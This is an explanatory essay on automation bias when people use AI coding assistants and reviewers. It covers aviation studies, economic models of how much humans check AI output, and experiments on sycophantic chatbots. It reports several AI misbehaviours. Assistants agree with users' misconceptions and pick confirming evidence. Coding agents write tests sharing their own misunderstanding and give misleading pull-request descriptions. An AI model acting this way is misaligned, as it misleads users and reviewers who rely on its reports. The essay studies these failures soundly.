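# Automation bias and the reinforcement of blind spots in work with AI coding assistants and advisory tools

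## What automation bias is and where it enters work with AI tools

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, at the expense of other evidence. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the early 1990s, and researchers have since found it in cancer screening, electrocardiogram reading and other work where people act on a computer's advice. Software development is a more recent addition to these fields. Developers now use some AI tools to write code and others to inspect it, so they can rely too heavily on a machine at several points while making one program.

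In an invented example, a developer at a subscription service asks an AI assistant for a function that checks whether a customer's subscription has expired. The assistant returns ten tidy lines that compare the stored expiry time with the server's local time. The database stores times in UTC, the international reference time, and a note beside the field gives the time zone, but the developer does not open that file. The tests pass because the test machine runs on UTC. An AI tool that reviews proposed changes then suggests a clearer variable name but does not mention time zones. A colleague reads the comment, sees no warning and approves the change. The live server runs on Singapore time, so customers lose access eight hours early.

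The developer made an error of commission, which means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong. The colleague made an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Several related terms describe other aspects of the same episode. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output for any reason, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It can go on for months without harm, since a colleague who skims whatever the AI reviewer lets through is complacent even on days when the code is sound. Anchoring means letting the first answer or location seen shape all later judgement, and it can happen without AI. If the colleague began at the variable name because an AI comment pointed there, and never reached the time comparison, a human's comment could have had the same effect.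 The developer may also have a blind spot, a kind of error that a person regularly fails to look for or notice. An assistant can make a blind spot more persistent, for instance through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with what the user already believes.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that accepting a machine's error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. If nobody had recorded the time zone anywhere, the developer would have over-relied on the assistant without showing automation bias. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, which matters when reviewers face long queues. They distinguish a weak form, in which the person never consults the available evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The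 developer showed the weak form by leaving the file unopened.

### From control rooms to cockpits

People worried about automation bias before the term existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and an operator stayed on to watch them. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop watching closely once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what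 they are.

Bainbridge also noted that someone who runs a plant by hand has a mental picture of its state, built from earlier predictions and decisions. Manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to form this picture. A person who only monitors the plant doesn't have it when something goes wrong. A developer who reviews code written by an AI system is in much the same position, because they made none of the decisions that produced it.

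Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA, and several others. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. Aviation Today (2000) described later simulated flights in which a false message announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

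Mosier and colleagues proposed in 1998 that people use automated cues to save effort, as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that automation bias and complacency both come from overtrust, a belief that the system is better than it is. If people overrate a tool, showing them its error rate should help, but if they are saving effort, it may change little until checking becomes easier or more worthwhile. People also sometimes rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already described operators who left superior automation unused, and later experiments found that people discounted an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperformed them.

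Early researchers mostly attributed automation bias to divided attention, as when a pilot flies and monitors at the same time. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found it in single tasks as well. That matters for code review, where the reviewer may be doing nothing but reading.

### An experiment with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an imperfect automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the instruments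 were always accurate but the aid was not.

The flights contained 100 events. For the aided group, the aid gave correct prompts on 88, no prompt on six and a wrong directive on another six. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the average counts:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 events with no prompt from the aid: missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive: directive followed | 3.92 | no directive to follow |
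| 88 events with a correct prompt: answered correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 events: answered correctly | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. The scoring was lenient, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing. The evidence on commission is weaker. The unaided group received no false directives, so the figure of 3.92 out of six has no control group for comparison. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives.

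In the 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, the aided participants did better than the unaided ones over the whole session, by about five events in 100. Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, which is true for the events the aid failed to announce.

Overtrust is probably not the whole explanation. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives, but the students who used it estimated both figures at about 82%. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. However, students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt they could hand responsibility over to it.

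Skitka's group then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Telling participants that they must verify every directive had no measurable effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of omissions. The participants were students doing a simplified task, so the numbers do not carry over to professional developers. Still, the result for pairs is a reason not to count on a second reader to cancel out the first one's reliance on a tool.

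### How code reaches production

Most software teams routinely have a second person read code changes. A developer writes a change and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. The developer then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review with a title and a description. In code review, the second person inspects the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. Merging adds the approved change to the project's main copy. The team releases production, the version that customers use, from this copy.

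Code review began as formal inspection, with assigned roles and meetings. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter modern form, in which a few reviewers respond quickly and on their own schedules. They rarely follow a fixed checklist, so a good deal depends on what they happen to notice.

Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer can accept them with a keystroke. A chat assistant supplies longer pieces of code with an explanation, which can be persuasive even when the code is faulty. In both cases, the typical danger is an error of commission at the writing stage.

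A coding agent carries out a whole task by itself, often including the tests and the pull request. If the agent has misunderstood what the code should do, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding, and passing them is then very little evidence that the code is correct. The pull request's description can also mislead the reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for review by several cooperating agents, gives an example in which an agent links a small interface change to an unrelated issue and the change's author approves the link without checking. Later agents summarise the change in the wrong context and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise.

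AI reviewers work at the last stage before merging. People can act on a mistaken comment, which is an error of commission, or overlook a problem because the AI didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (2025) presented the company's AI reviewer as something to use while waiting for a human. The AI's comments may therefore be on the page before the human reviewer starts to read, and could anchor that person's judgment.

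These tools are already common. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot performed more than one in five code reviews on the site by March 2026. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a private tracker, found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to late September. AI tools also review code that AI wrote. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

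Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five top-ranked comments, so someone who treated the absence of comments as clearance would have let through more than a quarter of them. It did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging (79.6%) than on bugs they had missed (64.2%), and performance dropped by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code. Some of the AI reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions as accurate, so an error in an agent's account of its own work can carry over into the review.

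### What a study must measure

To show automation bias, a study needs cases in which the AI is known to be wrong and a measure of how unaided people do on those same cases. The second requirement is easier to overlook. Suppose reviewers with an AI tool miss half of the defects that the tool also missed. Those defects may simply be difficult, and reviewers without the tool might miss half of them too. The study shows that the tool made people worse only if reviewers with it miss more of those defects than reviewers without it.

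Consider some invented figures. Reviewers working alone miss 30% of defects. With wrong advice they miss 50%, and with right advice 15%. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the average miss rate with the tool is

0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 50% = 18.5%.

Wrong advice raises the miss rate from 30% to 50%, which shows automation bias, but the tool still helps overall because the average miss rate falls from 30% to 18.5%. Among 1,000 defects, reviewers find 135 more because of right advice and miss 20 more because of wrong advice. On these figures, the tool helps on average as long as its advice is right more than about 57% of the time.

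This result assumes that all defects are equally serious and that the 50% stays the same. If the defects in the 20 extra misses were on average seven times as harmful as those in the 135 extra catches, the tool would do more harm than good. The 50% will also change if people check less as the AI improves. The students in the flight simulator showed the same combination of bias and benefit, with many more misses when the aid failed but a better score overall.

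A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of automation bias. A developer who accepts 95% of an assistant's suggestions may be behaving sensibly if 95% of them are right and checking them takes a lot of work. A developer who rejects half may still be accepting every incorrect one. Developers also sometimes discard suggestions they have accepted. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers accepted suggestions readily but eventually kept only 52% of them.

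The comparison that the test requires is seldom available for real failures. In February 2026 Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, began valuing a token at $1.12, a tiny fraction of its market price, and liquidated users' holdings as a result. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traced the error to a pull request that listed the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, and put the resulting bad debt at $1.8 million. Copilot had reviewed all four changed files and posted four comments, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, and the change then passed human review. The sequence resembles that of the subscription function, but it is unclear whether the AI wrote the faulty line, and nobody knows whether the human reviewer would have caught it without Copilot. Moonwell also had two other pricing-data failures within six months.

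## Economic models of how much people check an AI's work

Checking an AI's output is useful only when there is an error to find. A careful reader will often catch something if the AI is wrong one time in five, but rarely if it is wrong one time in a hundred. A person who checks less as the AI improves may therefore be weighing the effort against the likely gain, rather than being careless or overly impressed by the AI. Economic models make this reasoning precise and show how much under-checking can arise without any psychological bias.

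*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an early model from 2020 in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel", gathering less information once an AI often makes the final decision. A firm may then do better to let a person decide, even if the AI predicts more accurately.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a related problem, the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer who wants people to keep checking an AI's work has to give them an incentive, and this becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying a better AI, dropping human checks and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

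### Paying for correct results

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extended this result to a much wider range of payment schemes. In their model, an AI proposes an answer to each task and is wrong with probability p. A worker then chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI has made an error, the worker finds and corrects it with probability q(e). Extra effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns, and it costs the worker c(e), which rises faster and faster. The employer cannot see the effort. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, so

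accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

The worker knows p and never spoils a correct answer, which means that the model leaves out under-reliance.

Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct output. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the extra chance of detection that it brings. It also raises the worker's cost by c′(e). The worker stops adding effort when the two are equal, so the reward needed for a given level of effort is

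R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

Whenever p halves, R must double. Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p under every scheme in which pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, including schemes that check only a random sample. For more complicated rules, such as bonuses for reaching an accuracy target or pay that depends on agreement with other workers, they derive a lower bound that grows more slowly but still without limit. If the worker is indifferent to risk, this bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p.

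The general result is narrower than it sounds, because its proof requires a single payment rule to sustain the effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the current rate can design a rule for it. If p = 2%, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the employer wants an effort of 0.5, paying for each correct output requires R = 25. Paying only for perfect batches of 50 requires a bonus of about 41 per batch, or 0.82 per task. The bonus can be this small because a single missed error loses the worker all of it. But the employer must verify all 50 outputs, the batches must get larger as the AI improves, and the worker would earn the bonus only about 60% of the time, an uncertainty that a cautious person would dislike.

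The model also rules out negative payments. At the same effort and error rate, a fine of 25 for each wrong output would give the worker the same incentive as a reward of 25 for each right one, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task. A developer who expects serious blame for a production failure faces a similar penalty, so keeping that person alert may cost far less than the formula implies.

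### A better AI with a worse result

If the reward stays the same while the AI improves, the worker's best effort under the simple forms q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2 is e = Rp. The figures below illustrate this with R = 2.5. They are computed from the model and are not measurements of real workers. Escaped errors are AI errors that pass the human check.

| AI error rate (p) | Share of AI errors caught (e) | Escaped errors, as a share of all outputs | Escaped errors if the worker still caught 75% |
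|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 25% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the final work gets worse. At 10%, the work is only as good as it was at 30%, although the AI makes a third as many errors. Below 10%, the AI's improvement outweighs the drop in checking, and at 2% the final work is much better than it was at 30%, even though the worker catches only one AI error in twenty.

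The rate of escaped errors in this example is p(1 − Rp), which peaks when p = 1/(2R). Doubling the reward to 5 would move the peak to an AI error rate of 10% and halve its height to 5%. Other assumptions about effort and detection would move the peak or remove it altogether, so the example shows only that a better AI can lead to more escaped errors. The worker gains as the AI improves. Expected pay minus the cost of effort rises from about 2.0 to 2.1 as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 20%, so the worker has no reason to object to this change, even though it harms the employer.

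The results above assume that the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when the worker misjudges it. In the model, a person with limited capacity decides how much effort to give each project. A more capable AI lets them spend less effort on each project and finish more of them. If they judge the AI accurately, total output rises as the AI improves. If they overestimate it, they cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI reduces total output. If they underestimate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

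Qi and Wang's result for accurate beliefs looks more favorable than the table, partly because they count the extra projects. Accuracy per item can fall while the amount of good work rises. For a team that ships more features with slightly more bugs in each, this may be worthwhile, but much depends on how much harm a bug does and who bears it.

In the worked example, if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who knows this lets errors through in 7.5% of outputs. A worker who believes the error rate is 2% puts in an effort of only 0.05 and lets errors through in 9.5%. Correcting the belief would remove 2 percentage points, but the other 7.5 would remain because they come from the incentive.

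The model is too optimistic about highly accurate systems because it leaves out the effect of rarity on how easily errors are spotted. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. An employer who pays for high effort may therefore get less detection than q(e) implies. This hardly matters for the worker in the last row of the table, since at most 2% of outputs can be wrong.

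It also helps if people know where the AI is likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton advises firms to prefer systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the worked example, suppose the AI's 2% of errors all fall within a recognisable tenth of the tasks, where its error rate is 20%. The worker checks those tasks with an effort of 0.5 and ignores the rest. Average effort across all tasks is still 0.05, but escaped errors fall from 1.9% to 1%. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a skill separate from reviewing or correcting its work.

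### Sentinel tasks

Since checking declines because errors are rare, Yin and colleagues propose adding some back. A sentinel task is one in which the employer knows that the AI output is wrong, mixed in with ordinary work. The employer turns a share ρ of the tasks into sentinels and pays a bonus b for each one that the worker answers correctly. Pay for the remaining tasks is fixed. The worker cannot tell the tasks apart and so chooses an effort that maximises

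ρ × b × q(e) − c(e).

The worker's best choice of effort, e, satisfies ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e). With the same forms as before, this gives e = ρb. The AI's error rate does not appear in the formula, so the worker checks just as hard when the AI improves. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI errs in one task in five or one in five hundred. The bonuses cost 0.25 per task on average. At an AI error rate of 2%, paying for each correct output would cost nearly 25 per task to get the same effort.

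Companies that hire people to label data already mix in "gold" items to which they know the answers. A worker who approves everything will usually pass these checks because the AI is right about most gold items, but will fail every sentinel.

The remedy works only under several conditions. The employer must know the correct answer to each sentinel task and either control what the AI displays or have a stock of its past mistakes. Finding a planted error must take the same kind of checking as finding a natural one. The worker must know roughly how common sentinels are, or the bonus will not guide their effort. In code review, the employer must also keep every planted defect out of production, whether or not the reviewer finds it.

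Above all, workers must not recognise sentinels before checking them. Yin and colleagues show that effort depends on how likely the worker thinks an ordinary task is to be a sentinel. If the worker's estimate is 80% of the true rate, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the worker can recognise sentinels at a glance, effort on ordinary tasks falls to zero. Real past errors are harder to recognise than invented ones because their style doesn't give them away. However, a developer who has worked on a project for years may remember an old bug, while a hired labeller who sees thousands of unrelated items is less likely to remember one.

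Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on data from an election survey and a protein study. The scheme, combined with a better choice of which items to send to people, reduced the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein study. The workers in these tests were simulated and chose their effort according to the model. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers made only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort. The method can therefore tolerate some error in its assumptions, but none of the tests involved real people, so they provide no evidence about how people react when their employer plants mistakes in their work.

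### When reviews pile up

Even a reviewer with a strong incentive to catch errors has limited time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts while other tasks wait. An hour spent on one draft delays everything behind it, and the delay does more harm when the queue is long.

In their model, a reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs K. Reviewing reduces the remaining risk at a rate κ, which measures the reviewer's skill, and an hour of review costs θ in delays to other work. The first moments of review therefore bring a benefit of κ × K × π per hour. They are worthwhile only if this exceeds θ, or in other words if

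π > θ / (κK).

If a draft's risk is below this threshold, the reviewer accepts it unchecked. Otherwise, the reviewer checks it until the remaining risk falls to the threshold.

Bartolucci and Vivo calculate an example in which the same number of drafts arrive but more of them look risky. The extra review and repair work lengthens the queue, which raises θ and lifts the threshold for reviewing a draft from a 10.6% to a 32.9% chance of error. A draft with a 30% chance of error would have received about half an hour of review before the change, enough to reduce the risk to about 11%, but now receives none. Reviewers therefore let riskier drafts through when risky drafts are more common.

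This may be the right decision for the team as a whole, provided K includes all the harm an error does. If much of the harm falls on customers and the team does not count it, reviewers will set the threshold too high. The calculation probably also overstates how far the threshold rises. Bartolucci and Vivo keep K fixed as the queue grows, although repairs take up the same scarce hours as reviews. If a longer queue also raises K, reviewers have a reason to catch more errors early.

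Bartolucci and Vivo stress that their model does not assume a cognitive bias. The reviewers in it check less because checking has become more burdensome. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call this automation bias either, at least where the workload is unreasonable. But an overloaded reviewer and a complacent one can look the same to an observer, since both approve a risky change after a glance.

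The same model shows how AI can reduce the average time per task and still make the queue longer. For a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour, and tasks that arrive at random, the average wait before work begins is

wait = [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 + v) / 2] × m.

Here m is the average human time per task, u is the share of time the team is busy, and v measures how much the time varies from task to task (the variance divided by the square of the average). AI can lower m and u but raise v, because most drafts need only a short review while a few contain errors that the review misses and that take a long time to repair later. Every task queued behind a long repair has to wait.

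In the main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI it takes half an hour of review, and 15% of the drafts later need repairs that average about two hours and 20 minutes. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the variation, v, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait once more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the saving in average time then outweighs the added variation. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI.

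This comparison leaves out the time spent on the task itself. When that is included, a task that arrives in the quieter period takes about 93 minutes from start to finish with either method, because the faster work makes up for the longer wait. In this example, AI doesn't add much more than a minute to the total at any level of demand. Rarer but much longer repairs with the same average would slow the work noticeably, so a team needs to know how its repair times are distributed to tell whether it has this problem.

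AI can also let an overloaded team keep up with its work, but only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the task by hand. With the same task times and 1.1 tasks arriving per hour, the team would have to use AI for more than about 61% of tasks to keep up. It is easy to overestimate the time saved when another team or a customer deals with the failures, because the time they spend is easily left out of the calculation.

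### Who gains and who loses

The models so far assume that all workers are equally good at checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lets workers differ in how well they detect AI errors and how quickly they can do the task by hand. Each worker chooses whether to do the task by hand or delegate it to the AI, and how much, if at all, to check the AI's work. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The employer cares more about success and failure than the worker does, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

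In the main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces the worker's average payoff by 1.4 and the employer's by 2.6. The worker is therefore better off delegating, even without checking, if doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 in effort. The employer recovers only 30% of the effort saved.

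The following cases, computed from their formulas, show how much the results can vary. Speed and checking skill range from 0 to 1, and all four workers succeed 75% of the time without AI.

| Speed by hand | Checking skill | What the worker does | Success with AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Delegates and does not check | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Delegates and catches 58% of AI errors | 80% |
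| 0.75 | 0.2 | Works by hand | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | Delegates and catches 28% of AI errors | 72% |

At a speed of 0.5, the strong checker produces better work than either a person or the AI alone, while the weak checker has exactly the AI's success rate. At a speed of 0.75, the worker who is slightly better at checking does worse than the other, because the extra skill is enough to make delegation attractive to that worker but not to protect the employer.

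A better AI can cause the same kind of loss. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the cost to the worker of delegating without checking falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A worker with a speed of 0.8, for whom doing the task by hand costs 1 in effort, then switches to delegating it. If that worker is poor at checking, the success rate on the task drops from 75% to 70% because the AI has improved. The switch is sudden because workers in this model do best by delegating either everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that increases with the amount delegated, the change is more gradual, but some workers still do worse.

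One proposal is that employers who can observe checking should reward it directly. In the model, this leads more workers to check, and fewer workers' results get worse. In practice, employers might reward whatever is easiest to observe, such as time on a page or boxes ticked. These measures can reveal as little about whether someone actually checked the work as the logs kept by the plant operators Bainbridge described.

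Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases. With AI, this fell to 39.5%, and time per case fell by about a third. The AI alone matched the experts in 36.8% of cases. Under the model, one would expect this pattern from a weak checker who delegates, but the data come from a single person, and Huang and colleagues call the exercise an illustration rather than a validation.

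### Sensible economy or bias

These models cannot establish that people behave as they describe. They all assume that workers respond to incentives, and even on that the experimental evidence is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for correct answers relied less on AI advice and answered more accurately. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people rated AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant, paying them for accuracy neither reduced over-reliance nor significantly improved their overall accuracy. Money may have little effect if people are already trying their best, or if they cannot tell which outputs need more attention. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters is a more direct test because it varied the quality of the AI.

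The models also give no way to infer why someone checks little from the level of checking alone. Suppose two developers use an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and both put in an effort of 0.05. In the worked example, one may have a reward of 2.5 and wrongly believe that the AI errs only 2% of the time, while the other may know the true rate but have a reward of only 0.5. Their acceptance rates and escaped errors would be identical, even though only the first developer gives the AI more weight than its reliability warrants. The second is making a sensible choice given the low reward.

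Some definitions of automation bias would cover both developers. The second leaves available evidence unread, which is enough for the weak form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. The distinction still matters for changing the behaviour. Telling the developers the AI's true error rate should make the first one check more but not the second, while a higher reward should affect both. The students in Skitka's flight simulator fit neither description neatly, since they often followed wrong directives from an aid whose reliability they underestimated. They may have done so partly to save effort for the tracking task, but the experiment did not measure how much that effort was worth to them.

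## How an assistant can strengthen a user's mistaken beliefs

Real users usually have their own opinion about the answer, unlike the workers in the economic models, who may misjudge the AI but have no such opinion. A developer who asks for help with a bug often suspects a cause already, and a doctor or recruiter may form an impression before opening the tool. If that opinion is wrong, using an assistant can make it more persistent in three ways. The assistant can agree with the user, which looks like added evidence. The user can accept only the advice that matches what they already thought. Or, if a company trained the system on people's biased judgements, the system can pass that bias on to its users in a stronger form. It matters which of these is happening, because making an assistant less agreeable doesn't help a user who discards unwelcome advice.

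### When agreement looks like evidence

A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with the user, can mislead without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes an assistant that selects examples to fit what the user has said, and a user who counts those examples as independent evidence. This user has no confirmation bias, uses Bayes' rule to revise probabilities correctly in light of new evidence, and is mistaken only about where the evidence came from.

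Suppose an online shop sometimes shows customers an old price. The developer suspects the cache, which stores recently used data so that the program does not have to fetch it again, and gives this explanation a 60% probability. The developer gives the other 40% to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The developer mentions the cache to the assistant and asks it to search the logs. The assistant returns three findings, each twice as likely under a cache fault as under a race condition. Each finding doubles the odds of a cache fault, from 1.5 to 1 up to 3, 6 and then 12 to 1, so the developer's confidence rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92%.

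Large logs contain entries that fit almost any theory, and the assistant selected its three findings to fit the cache explanation. If it would have found three such entries whatever the cause, they are not evidence for either explanation, and the developer should have stayed at 60%. All three findings may be true, so checking each one against the logs would not expose the problem.

In symbols, the user starts with some initial data d₀, states a hypothesis h*, receives a new example d₁ and updates the probability of every hypothesis h:

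p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

An unbiased assistant draws each example d₁ from the true process, so after enough examples the user's belief converges on the truth, or on the closest available hypothesis. A sycophantic assistant draws d₁ from p(d | h*), as though the user's hypothesis h* were true. The user updates with the same formula, but their belief converges on h* instead.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users learns nothing on average. Suppose 1,000 developers all believe the cache fault is 60% likely and the race condition 40% likely, and 600 of them name the cache while 400 name the race condition. The assistant gives each developer one finding, which points to the fault they named two times in three and otherwise to the other. Average belief in the cache fault rises to about 64% among those who named it and falls to about 54% among the rest,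 but the average across all 1,000 stays at exactly 60%, whichever fault is real. If the race condition is real, an unbiased assistant would lower that average to about 54% with its first finding and further with later ones.

The proof assumes that people name each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Many people would instead name the fault they think more likely. If all 1,000 developers did so, average belief in the cache fault would rise to 64% even if the cache were working perfectly.

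### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then supplied two more sequences, one at a time, and the participant guessed and rated again after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, so a natural guess such as "numbers that go up by two" is too narrow.

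The chatbot came in five versions. One gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "goes up by two". Another gave sequences that broke the guess but obeyed the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third ignored the guess and took random even numbers from a list. The default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences. Participants with a fifth version, which had instructions to praise their thinking, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The results for the other four were:

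| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to last guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The gap is too large to be chance and is hard to attribute to drop-out. About 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group that received confirming sequences, but even if everyone who dropped out of the random group is counted as a failure, about 25% of that group found the rule.

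In the comparison closest to the theory, the gap between confirming and disconfirming sequences (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that counterexamples help people find the truth. The counterexamples may have ruled out too little. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", whereas a random sequence can break both the order and the spacing. Each participant also saw only two new sequences.

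Batista and Griffiths describe the default chatbot as equivalent to the one that always confirmed. Their equivalence test for finding the rule was not demanding, since it tolerated a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's success rate. The default group's confidence also rose only slightly. Notably, though, it did not fall, even though nearly everyone in the group was wrong, while confidence fell steeply in the groups that saw awkward examples.

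Participants in the number task could not propose sequences of their own, whereas a developer can usually run a test, for instance by switching the cache off to see whether the old prices disappear. The task doesn't show whether people run such tests after an assistant has agreed with them.

### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied a task closer to software work. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to debug two short programs that trained models, one to predict income and the other to rate wine. Each program contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data or inputs on very different scales. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Before using the chatbot, they wrote down their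 theories, and the researchers encouraged them to start the conversation with these.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one answered, a separate model with access to the solutions identified the misconceptions in the student's message and gave the chatbot a list of them. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the listed misconceptions.

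Bo and colleagues scored each repaired model by its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. They spent about 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot, for example by adding conceptually wrong code after it had endorsed a misconception, compared with 3% for the other chatbot.

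The students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and acted on the answers about equally often, but the answers differed. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a misconceived question, received a confirmation and irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run. The student later said, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

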